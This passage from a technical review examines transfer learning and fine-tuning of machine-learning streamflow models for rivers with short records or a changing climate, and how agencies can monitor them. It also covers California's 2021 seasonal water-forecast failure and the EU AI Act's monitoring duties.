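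The shortest river record in the study was one year. Adapting the model to one year of data reduced its error by about 9% with both fine-tuning and TAM-RL. Five years of data reduced it by 13% with fine-tuning and 15% with TAM-RL. The experiment can't show whether a few weeks or months of data would help or harm.

TAM-RL was the best method without access to site properties, but it had only a small advantage over plain fine-tuning of a model that had them. Its error was lower in four of the seven columns, twice by less than 0.01. An agency with good catchment descriptions therefore gains little from the more elaborate method, though TAM-RL can recover much of the missing information from the local record when such descriptions are unavailable.

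On the rivers, with one year of data, TAM-RL's encoder alone gave an error of 1.39, slightly worse than the unadapted LSTM with site properties. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 1.24.

In the SubGD experiment, which used simulated rivers, meta-learning beat ordinary pre-training by a wide margin. But on British rivers, even with five years of local data, MAML was less accurate than an LSTM that used catchment properties and no local data. None of the models in the SubGD experiment appears to have had catchment properties, so meta-learning may have seemed so valuable there because it made up for the lack of information that river models normally have.

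In the British test, adaptation with data from one decade still helped in the next. But the researchers did not choose the two decades to differ in climate, and they did not report errors for floods or droughts.

### Transfer to rivers with short records

Several other groups have trained an LSTM on rivers with long records and fine-tuned it on measured flows elsewhere, which hydrologists call transfer learning. In *Transfer learning framework for streamflow prediction in large-scale transboundary catchments*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) used seven gauges in the Irrawaddy basin, which is mostly in Myanmar. They fine-tuned on one year, 2005, and tested on the next five. In *A climate similarity-based transfer learning framework using global Caravan dataset*, a preprint from August 2026, Ahouandjinou, Bossa and colleagues used five gauges on the Ouémé in Benin, training on data from 1996–2012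 and testing on data from 2016–2020. Jia and colleagues cite a similar transfer from American rivers to two basins in China.

| Rivers | Local data | Model without transfer | Its score | Score with transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrawaddy | 1 year | Process-based model | NSE 0.655 | NSE 0.817 |
| Irrawaddy | 5 years | LSTM trained only on local data | NSE 0.833 | NSE 0.872 |
| Two Chinese basins | 7 years | LSTM trained only on local data | NSE 0.69 and 0.56 | NSE 0.71 and 0.62 |
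| Ouémé | Up to 17 years | LSTM trained only on local data | KGE 0.65 | KGE 0.75 |

The Irrawaddy scores are means over the gauges, and the Ouémé scores are medians. On the Irrawaddy, the model scored 0.817 with transfer and one year of data, close to the 0.833 it scored with five years of data and no transfer. But the sample is only seven gauges, and the model trained on all of them at once. They are also on the same river system, so water that passes an upstream gauge passes the downstream ones too.

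In Benin, transfer helped most at gauges with short records or few recorded floods. It made little difference at the basin's outlet, which has a good record. Although the overall score improved, every version of the model still underestimated peak flows, which is the most important problem for flood warnings.

An agency that can download a global model needs to know whether adapting it works better than using it as it is. These comparisons don't test that. Their baseline is an LSTM trained on one river or a handful of them, which is weak, and hydrologists already advise against relying on such a model.

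*A novel hybrid fine-tuning method for supercharging deep learning model development*, a 2025 preprint by Jahangir, Quilty and colleagues, comes closer to that comparison. The study used 421 American and 324 German catchments, and fine-tuning improved a regional LSTM's median NSE by 13% on catchments outside its training data. The local records were long, about 23 years in the United States and 29 in Germany, so the result doesn't show how well fine-tuning works with a short one. The German test years (2001–2020) came after the training years (1970–1999), so the experiment spans some real warming, but it was not designed to separate the effect of warming from the effect of moving to a new river.

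One method replaces the LSTM's last layer with a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, and leaves the rest of the LSTM unchanged. It runs on an ordinary workstation, which helps agencies without specialised hardware. But a standard random forest predicts averages of flows in its training data, so it cannot predict a flood larger than the largest in the local record. That limit could be much lower than the largest flow the original LSTM can predict, especially at a new gauge.

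### Results for extremes and for very small data sets

Jia's group tested pre-training on weather records and evaluated the predictions of high and low flows. They fine-tuned the pre-trained network on small fractions of one year's flow data from the German basins and compared it with a network trained only on the flow data.

With 0.5% of a year of data, or about two days per basin, the pre-trained network's median NSE was 0.14 higher, both on those basins and on 317 others outside the training data. With 1% of a year, its median error in flood peaks on the other basins was 14 percentage points lower, and its bias on the lowest 30% of flows was 21 points lower.

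Pre-training stopped helping models trained on many basins once they had more than about 10% of a year of flow data, roughly five weeks per basin. It still helped models of a single river with a full year of data. The experiment concerns a region where every river has almost no data. An agency that adapts a model already trained on thousands of well-measured rivers starts from a much better position, so it should not expect gains this large.

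### Which places the starting model should learn from

Ahouandjinou's group ranked tropical catchments from several continents by how closely their annual rainfall and its seasonal pattern matched those of the Ouémé catchment in Benin. Pre-training on the 50 most similar catchments gave the best results, and adding the next 50 or 100 made the adapted model slightly worse. The group also cites research in Central Asia, where a model pre-trained on an unselected mix of rivers and then adapted was less accurate than one trained only on local data.

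The Irrawaddy results are less clear. After adaptation with five years of data, starting models from Chile, the United States and Britain had mean NSEs of 0.872, 0.872 and 0.865. The Chilean model had been much less accurate than the British one on its own rivers (a median NSE of 0.78 against 0.89), so a model's original accuracy was a poor predictor of its accuracy after adaptation. The choice of starting model mattered most at Hkamti, the gauge where the local LSTM did worst. The NSE there was 0.857 with the Chilean model and 0.778 with the British one.

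Choosing catchments with climates similar to the river's present one tends to exclude the hotter, drier catchments that resemble its future climate, a drawback these tests could not detect. The model may then be more accurate over the next five years but less accurate over the following thirty. An agency that needs good predictions for both periods should add catchments that resemble its projected climate, and check on recent local data that adding them does not make the model less accurate.

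A model trained on a few local measurements can be more accurate than one trained entirely on a different climate. In *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2020), the researchers simulated a lake under Florida's weather, trained a network on the results and applied it to Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Its error in water temperature was 9.1 °C. A network with no pre-training had an error of 4.1 °C after learning from 0.2% of Lake Mendota's measurements, and 2.1 °C after learning from 2%. Fine-tuning the Florida model on 2% of the measurements also improved it greatly. The move from Florida to Wisconsin is a far larger change in climate than any expected warming, and in the opposite direction.

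### Adapting to a warmer climate in simulations

None of these river experiments adapts a model with a few observations from the start of a warmer or drier period and then tests it later in that period. ECMWF adapted its weather model after an upgrade to the physics-based system that supplies the model's starting conditions, but this was a response to a change in the source of the input data rather than a change in climate. Climate modellers have run more direct tests, because simulations can supply data from a future climate.

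Sun, Pahlavan and colleagues (2023), in *Data Imbalance, Uncertainty Quantification, and Generalization via Transfer Learning in Data-driven Parameterizations*, studied gravity waves. Mountains, storms and weather fronts set off these ripples in the air, which slow or speed up winds high in the atmosphere. Many are too small for a climate model's grid, so the model estimates their effect with separate equations. The team trained neural networks to imitate those equations in a pre-industrial climate, then tested the networks in a simulation with four times as much carbon dioxide and a sea surface 4 °C warmer.

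The networks became less accurate in the warmer climate. Retraining one layer on data from that climate, about 1% as much as the original training used, improved them significantly. Earlier work on simpler flows had found that the best layer to retrain may be the first hidden layer rather than the last. River modellers who retrain only the last layer may therefore be choosing the wrong one for a change in climate, although nobody has established that this finding applies to LSTMs.

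This is a clean example of an input shift, because the weather fed to the networks differs between the two climates while the equations they emulate stay the same. Retraining corrected poor extrapolation, but the experiment did not test whether it can correct for a changed response, like that of the Victorian catchments after the Millennium Drought.

Dheeshjith, Subel and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Emulating Ocean Climate Variability across CO2 forcing*, came closer to an agency's situation because their test climate had more carbon dioxide than the climate that supplied the adaptation data. They trained a network on 4,000 days of a pre-industrial ocean simulation to predict the next day's surface temperature and currents from today's values, the wind and the air temperature. They then fine-tuned it on 40, 200 or 1,000 consecutive days from a simulation in which carbon dioxide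 doubles, and tested it on a period after carbon dioxide had more than doubled.

Without adaptation, the network made the warmer ocean too cold almost everywhere, though it still reproduced the timing of El Niño. Fine-tuning on 40 days of data removed the general cold bias but introduced warm errors in the Southern Ocean and made the network worse at low temperatures, possibly because it overfitted. The results improved considerably with 200 days of data and again with 1,000. A simple correction can also remove a uniform bias, so fine-tuning would have to beat such a correction to justify the added risk.

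The small percentages in these studies are misleading for anyone with a single gauge. Sun's group drew 2,000 training examples from each of 55,296 grid columns, about 110 million in total, so 1% is still about a million examples. Each day of the ocean simulation is a map of the whole globe, so 40 days include both tropical and polar water. Forty days at a river gauge give 40 numbers from one place, usually in one season.

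More data can also make the starting model less important. *Hybrid physics-data-driven modeling for sea ice thermodynamics and transfer learning* (2026) compares fine-tuning with training from scratch when a network moves between two configurations of a sea-ice model. Fine-tuning had a clear advantage in one of the two cases when only a few years of data were available, and the results of the two approaches converged as the record grew. The climate did not change in this test.

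Researchers can also train networks on simulations and then adapt them to measurements. *Transferring climate change physical knowledge* (2023) did this with climate simulations and observations for 1979–2022, which include several decades of real warming. It used a low learning rate in the second stage to preserve what the networks had already learned. For a river, a network could train on simulated flows from a warmer climate and then on a short measured record, but the simulated flows would carry the errors of the model that produced them.

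## Deciding when to adapt and monitoring the result

No published experiment settles whether adaptation will help on a particular river, so an agency has to judge from its own short record. It should first work out how large a change it can detect from that record. If it then adapts the model, it has to keep checking the result for as long as it uses the model.

### What a short record can reveal

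Daily flows, like a model's daily errors, are correlated from one day to the next. If the correlation is 0.95, a year of readings is worth only about

365 × (1 − 0.95) / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 9

independent values. All nine come from the same year, which may have been unusually wet or dry.

To detect a lasting change in average flow, the agency has to compare whole years. Suppose yearly flow has a standard deviation of 25% of its mean, and the true mean has fallen by 10%. The average of n years has a standard error of 25%/√n, so the fall equals two standard errors after 25 years. If the agency uses two standard errors as its threshold, it has only about an even chance of detecting the fall at that point, because the measured fall will be smaller than 10% about half the time. For an 80% chance it would need about 50 years. These figures assume that the agency knows the old mean exactly and that the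 years are independent. With mild long memory (a Hurst coefficient of 0.6), the fall would take 56 years to equal two standard errors, instead of 25.

Rare floods provide even less information. The probability of ten years without a "100-year flood" is 0.90 if the yearly chance is still 1% (0.99¹⁰), and 0.82 if it has doubled (0.98¹⁰). A forecaster who initially thought the two equally likely would give the doubled risk a 47% chance after ten years without such a flood, or a 66% chance after ten years with at least one.

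A rainfall–runoff model makes a change in the catchment easier to detect because it accounts for the weather, which causes most of the variation in flow between years. If the model's yearly error has a standard deviation of 10%, a 10% change in the catchment's response reaches two standard errors after four years. A 30% loss, at the lower end of the usual range in the Millennium Drought, reaches three standard errors in the first year. The agency should therefore look for change in the model's errors rather than in the flow, and compare those errors with earlier ones from similar weather. A known cause, such as a falling water table, can justify adapting the model sooner.

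### Comparing the adapted model with simpler options

A cautious agency would go through these steps:

1. Choose the score, the length of the trial and the margin by which the adapted model must win.
2. Adapt the model on the earlier part of the recent record.
3. On the later part, score the adapted model, the unchanged model and the unchanged model with a bias correction.
4. Test the adapted model on floods and droughts that were not in the support set.
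5. Run the old and adapted models side by side, and keep the old one ready to return to.

The test data must be from a later period than the support set. If the agency picks test days at random, most of them will fall next to a day used for adaptation and have nearly the same flow, so an overfitted model will look accurate.

A one-year trial can reveal only clear differences in performance. If the adapted model is only as good as the unchanged one, it still has a 19% chance of having the smaller error in at least 8 of 12 months, and a 2% chance in at least 10. Errors persist from month to month, so the real probabilities are somewhat higher. Counting months also ignores the size of the errors, and one badly forecast flood can matter more than eleven months of good forecasts. If the adapted model does no better than the bias correction, the correction is the better choice because it is easier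 to understand and undo.

### Forgetting floods and droughts

Fine-tuning can damage a model's predictions for weather that is missing from the support set. Machine-learning researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting.

Adapting a model can lower its average error while making its forecasts of rare events worse. Suppose an agency adapts a model during a dry year. Its typical error falls from 20% to 12% on ordinary days, which make up 95% of the record, but rises from 25% to 60% on flood days. The average error still drops from about 20% to 14%.

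If the river has an older record, the agency can run both the original and fine-tuned models on its past floods and droughts. A model that has correctly adapted to a changed catchment may do slightly worse on these events, because the catchment responded differently then, but it should not miss them altogether. Without an older record, the agency can run both models on the same large design storm and compare the predicted peaks. If fine-tuning on a dry year has halved the peak, the agency needs a physical reason to believe the lower peak.

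Mixing data from the original training rivers into the fine-tuning can limit forgetting, because errors on their floods still affect the weights. Another option is to use the adapted model only in conditions like those of the support set and return gradually to the old model outside them. This prevents fine-tuning from making flood forecasts worse, but it also leaves them uncorrected if the catchment has changed.

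### Why the rules should come first

If an agency checks a model every month and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). If it retrains after every alarm, it will keep fitting the model to chance variation. It should therefore decide in advance how large an error, over how long a period, will make it restore the old model or adapt again. These limits should reflect the harm that errors cause, so a flood service might act after one badly missed flood but tolerate months of small errors in low flow.

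The agency can return to the old model quickly only if it has kept everything needed to run it, including the code that prepares its inputs. Running the old model every day takes little computing and lets the agency keep comparing it with the adapted one.

### What to monitor

The agency should record errors separately for each season and flow level, since a yearly average can hide a growing error in the snowmelt season. Grouping days by predicted flow is safer than grouping them by observed flow, because days with high observed flow include many that the model underestimated by chance. In *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, Gallant and Wilson (2026) found that their models underestimated flow by an average of 1.30 mm a day in the top tenth of observed flows, but by 0.25 mm in the top tenth of predicted flows.

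Inputs can give an earlier warning than errors, because the agency has them before it knows the flow. It can store each input's range in the training data for each month and flag any day when an input falls outside that range. It should also check for unusual combinations, such as a very hot day with little sunshine. A flag is a reason for caution, but the prediction may still be accurate. A lack of flags does not rule out a response change, in which familiar weather produces unfamiliar flow.

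Many forecasts include a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside. An honest 80% interval misses one time in five, so an agency with one outcome a year needs to know how many misses to expect:

| Misses in five independent years | Probability if the intervals cover 80% | Probability if they really cover 50% |
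| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 67% | 97% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 81% |
| At least 3 | 6% | 50% |

Three misses in five years are good evidence that the intervals are too narrow. But an agency that waits for three misses will overlook badly overconfident intervals half the time. Monitoring more rivers helps less than it seems to, because one drought can cause misses on all of them.

Misses above and below the interval should be counted separately, since a run of misses on one side suggests bias rather than an interval that is too narrow. *WRverification help* describes a public display from the California-Nevada River Forecast Center, an office of the US National Weather Service. The display compares how often outcomes fell within each of three forecast ranges with how often they should have.

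### When ten models agree and are wrong

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several copies of an LSTM from different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions differ. Gallant and Wilson tested this with ten copies on 269 catchments without dams or diversions in western Canada. They trained the models on 1980–2005 and tested them on 2013–2022, where the median NSE was 0.75. They then calculated

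factor = standard deviation of the errors / (spread × √(11/10))

The square root corrects for having only ten copies. If the copies typically differ by 0.5 mm a day and the errors have a standard deviation of 2.1 mm, the factor is 4. A factor of 1 would mean that the spread matched the error.

The factor was about 2 at the lowest predicted flows and about 4 at the highest. If errors follow a bell curve, an "80% interval" calculated from the spread would contain the true flow only 48% of the time at a factor of 2, and 25% of the time at a factor of 4. The mismatch was larger still for flows that were rare in the training period:

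| Observed flow, compared with the same river in 1980–2005 | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Above the 90th percentile | 5.7 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 10.4 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | 14.4 |
| Above the maximum | 17.9 |

Such flows were also becoming more common. Days above the old 99.9th percentile occurred 2.3 times as often in the test years as in the training years.

The copies share training data, rainfall inputs and structure, so they also share many errors, which do not appear in the spread of their predictions. If all ten copies flatten the same flood peak, their predicted flows will be close together but far too low.

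Part of the mismatch comes from the gauges, which are least accurate in large floods, with typical errors of 10–20% and more where hydrologists have to extend the rating curve. Gallant and Wilson therefore put more weight on the growth of the factor than on its size. The factor of 18 also comes from grouping days by observed flow, which favours days that the models missed. They give no equivalent factor for days grouped by predicted flow, so the rise from 2 to 4 is the safer finding.

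The spread among the copies' predictions ranked the errors well. Discarding the 10% of days on which the copies disagreed most cut the typical error on the remaining days by 71%. But discarding the 10% of days with the highest predicted flow, which needs only the average prediction, cut it by 65%. Much of the ranking therefore reflects that large flows have large errors.

The correction to the spread has to depend on predicted flow. Multiplying every spread by the same number would not work, because the error grew about 2.5-fold each time the spread doubled. An agency can estimate the correction from errors in years outside the training data, but it has no such errors for floods larger than any on record.

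### What conformal prediction can promise

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from a model's past errors. Suppose an agency has 99 days that the model did not train on. It sorts the errors by size, ignoring their sign, and takes the 80th smallest, say 2 cubic metres per second. The interval for a new day is the forecast plus or minus 2.

If the new day is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 days is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval then contains the true flow with at least 80% probability, however poor the model is.

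The coverage guarantee applies to the average over all days. Intervals that cover 84% of ordinary days but only 44% of days in the highest tenth still cover 80% overall. The guarantee also assumes that old and new days are exchangeable, and climate change breaks that assumption. If the total variation distance between the old and new days is 0.3, the guaranteed coverage drops from 80% to 50%.

For an input shift, the agency can weight each past day by how common its weather is now divided by how common it was then. This restores the guarantee if the agency knows the ratio and the old data include every kind of weather that now occurs. In practice, the agency has to estimate the ratio, which is hardest for extreme weather. Weighting by weather cannot correct for a response change.

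Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a different approach in 2021, which adjusts the interval after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (0.2 − missₜ)

Here α is the miss rate used to set the next interval, and missₜ is 1 if today's flow fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.05, each miss lowers α by 0.04, which widens the next interval, while each success raises α by 0.01. Over time the share of misses approaches 20%, however the climate or the catchment changes. After a year of daily readings, it is certain to be within 5 percentage points of 20%.

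This guarantee, too, holds only on average, so the intervals could miss every flood and still meet it by covering more outcomes on calm days. The method also needs frequent outcomes. A seasonal water supply forecast has only one outcome a year, and ten years are too few for the method to guarantee anything.

### California's forecasts in 2021

A seasonal forecast of this kind failed in California in 2021. The model was a statistical equation, so its failure is evidence about relying on past records, not about deep learning.

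From February to May, California's Department of Water Resources forecasts how much water will run off each major mountain watershed between April and July. It publishes a median and an 80% range. According to the California State Auditor's *Department of Water Resources* (2023), the forecasting equation used measured rain, snow and runoff, and generally used historical medians for the months ahead.

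In February 2021, the median forecasts were at least twice the actual runoff in most watersheds. The average error was above 100%, compared with about 20% to 50% in the previous four years. In the Sacramento and San Joaquin regions together, the actual runoff was 3.5 million acre-feet:

| Forecast month | Median forecast (million acre-feet) | Excess over actual runoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 7.0 | 100% |
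| March | 6.0 | 71% |
| April | 5.7 | 63% |
| May | 4.0 | 14% |

Even the bottom of April's 80% range was 385,000 acre-feet too high.

The snowpack was about 60% of average, but much of the meltwater soaked into soil that had dried out in the hot summer of 2020. The equation had no input for soil moisture or temperature, so it could not distinguish snow on dry ground from snow on wet ground. The federal forecast centre's model tracked soil moisture and temperature. The centre also forecast too much water, but it lowered its figures much faster. In March, department staff asked why the federal forecasts were so much lower and learned that soil moisture was the likely reason. They struggled to adjust their own model because it had no input for soil moisture.

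The inflated forecasts raised the flow that the El Dorado Irrigation District had to leave in its river. The district's director of operations estimated that it lost the chance to store 925 acre-feet of water, a year's supply for about 2,750 households. The damage could have been worse, because the forecasts also help determine how much water the large state and federal projects must release. The error did not change those requirements because the year was already in the driest official category.

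The warning signs went back to at least 2008, when the department wrote that historical patterns alone could no longer guide water forecasts. In 2018 its staff reported that errors had grown in most basins since 1997. *Skill Assessment of Water Supply Forecasts for Western Sierra Nevada Watersheds* concluded that forecasts there would probably become less accurate as temperatures rose. The department had hired the US Geological Survey in 2010 to develop new models, but abandoned them in 2019 because it found them too slow to develop and too complex to run. It had no formal process for deciding how to respond to growing errors.

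### The audit and what followed

The California State Auditor recommended that every year the department compare each monthly forecast with actual runoff, using several measures, and look for the causes of unusually large errors. It should then evaluate new methods, plan improvements and publish the results. The auditor also wanted the department to publish criteria for deciding when a new model was accurate enough for each watershed.

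The department's existing goal was for runoff to fall within the 80% range. The auditor considered this goal insufficient because a range can be too wide to be useful. For example, the February 2021 range for the San Joaquin Valley covered three official categories, from "critical" to "below normal".

The department disagreed that it had been slow to account for climate change. It pointed to its climate programme, begun in 2008, and argued that new tools take time to become reliable enough for daily use. Its director wrote, "No amount of paperwork will solve the challenges of climate change." The auditor replied that the department had made only limited progress on its forecasting model in the 15 years since it recognised the need. The auditor's position is better supported, since the department's own staff had measured the growing errors. The department did agree to set up a formal evaluation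 process.

It had already shortened the record behind its equations from 50 years to 30. The shorter record better represents the present climate, but it raises the standard error of an average by 29% if the years are independent.

By May 2024 the department had fully implemented the evaluation process but only partly implemented the new model, according to the auditor's assessment in the California Legislature's *SB 224* (2025). The department had planned to switch to the model by the 2025 water year, but now expected to need another five to ten years because of budget constraints.

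Legislators passed SB 224, which would have required updated models by January 2027, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In his veto message, he called the bill unnecessary and said he was satisfied with the department's response to the audit (California State Senate, *Governor's Vetoes*, 2025). The legislature did not override the veto before its time to do so ran out in March 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 224*). The California State Auditor's *Recommendations Not Fully Implemented After One Year* (2026) still counted one unfinished recommendation from the water audit in August 2026 but did not identify it.

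Spring 2026 resembled spring 2021, with record warmth and about half the usual snow. Nemeth (2026), who directs the California Department of Water Resources, describes what the department has added since 2021 in *DWR Continues to Improve Forecasting as Spring Heats up in California*. The department now runs a physics-based snow model in key watersheds, estimates soil moisture from a limited number of sensors, and compares its forecasts with those of other agencies.

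These additions address the main cause of the 2021 error, but the forecasts still depend partly on historical conditions. The California Department of Water Resources (2026) explained in March that its forecasts used three days of observed weather and up to ten days of weather forecasts, then assumed the historical median for the rest of the season. March was unprecedentedly warm. In late April, runoff forecasts remained far below normal in most of the area despite a wet month, according to the California-Nevada River Forecast Center's *Water Resources Update* (2026). Comparing the department's 2026 forecasts with the measured April–July runoff would test the new tools in the kind of year the department adopted them for.

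### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

California's audit led to recommendations, whereas the European Union's AI Act legally requires some monitoring. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be used as a safety component in water supply. A safety component protects the infrastructure or people's safety but is not necessary for the infrastructure to function. The Act's example is a system that monitors water pressure. A river model that triggers protective action at a waterworks could qualify. A seasonal forecast used only for planning or a public flood warning probably would not.

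The provider of a high-risk system must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The organisation that uses the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system may pose a risk, the organisation must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Providers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

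Adapting a model can shift legal duties to the agency that adapts it, because an agency that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider. Fine-tuning might count as a substantial modification if the original provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose.

The Act originally required these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so an agency should confirm that the later date is in force before relying on it.
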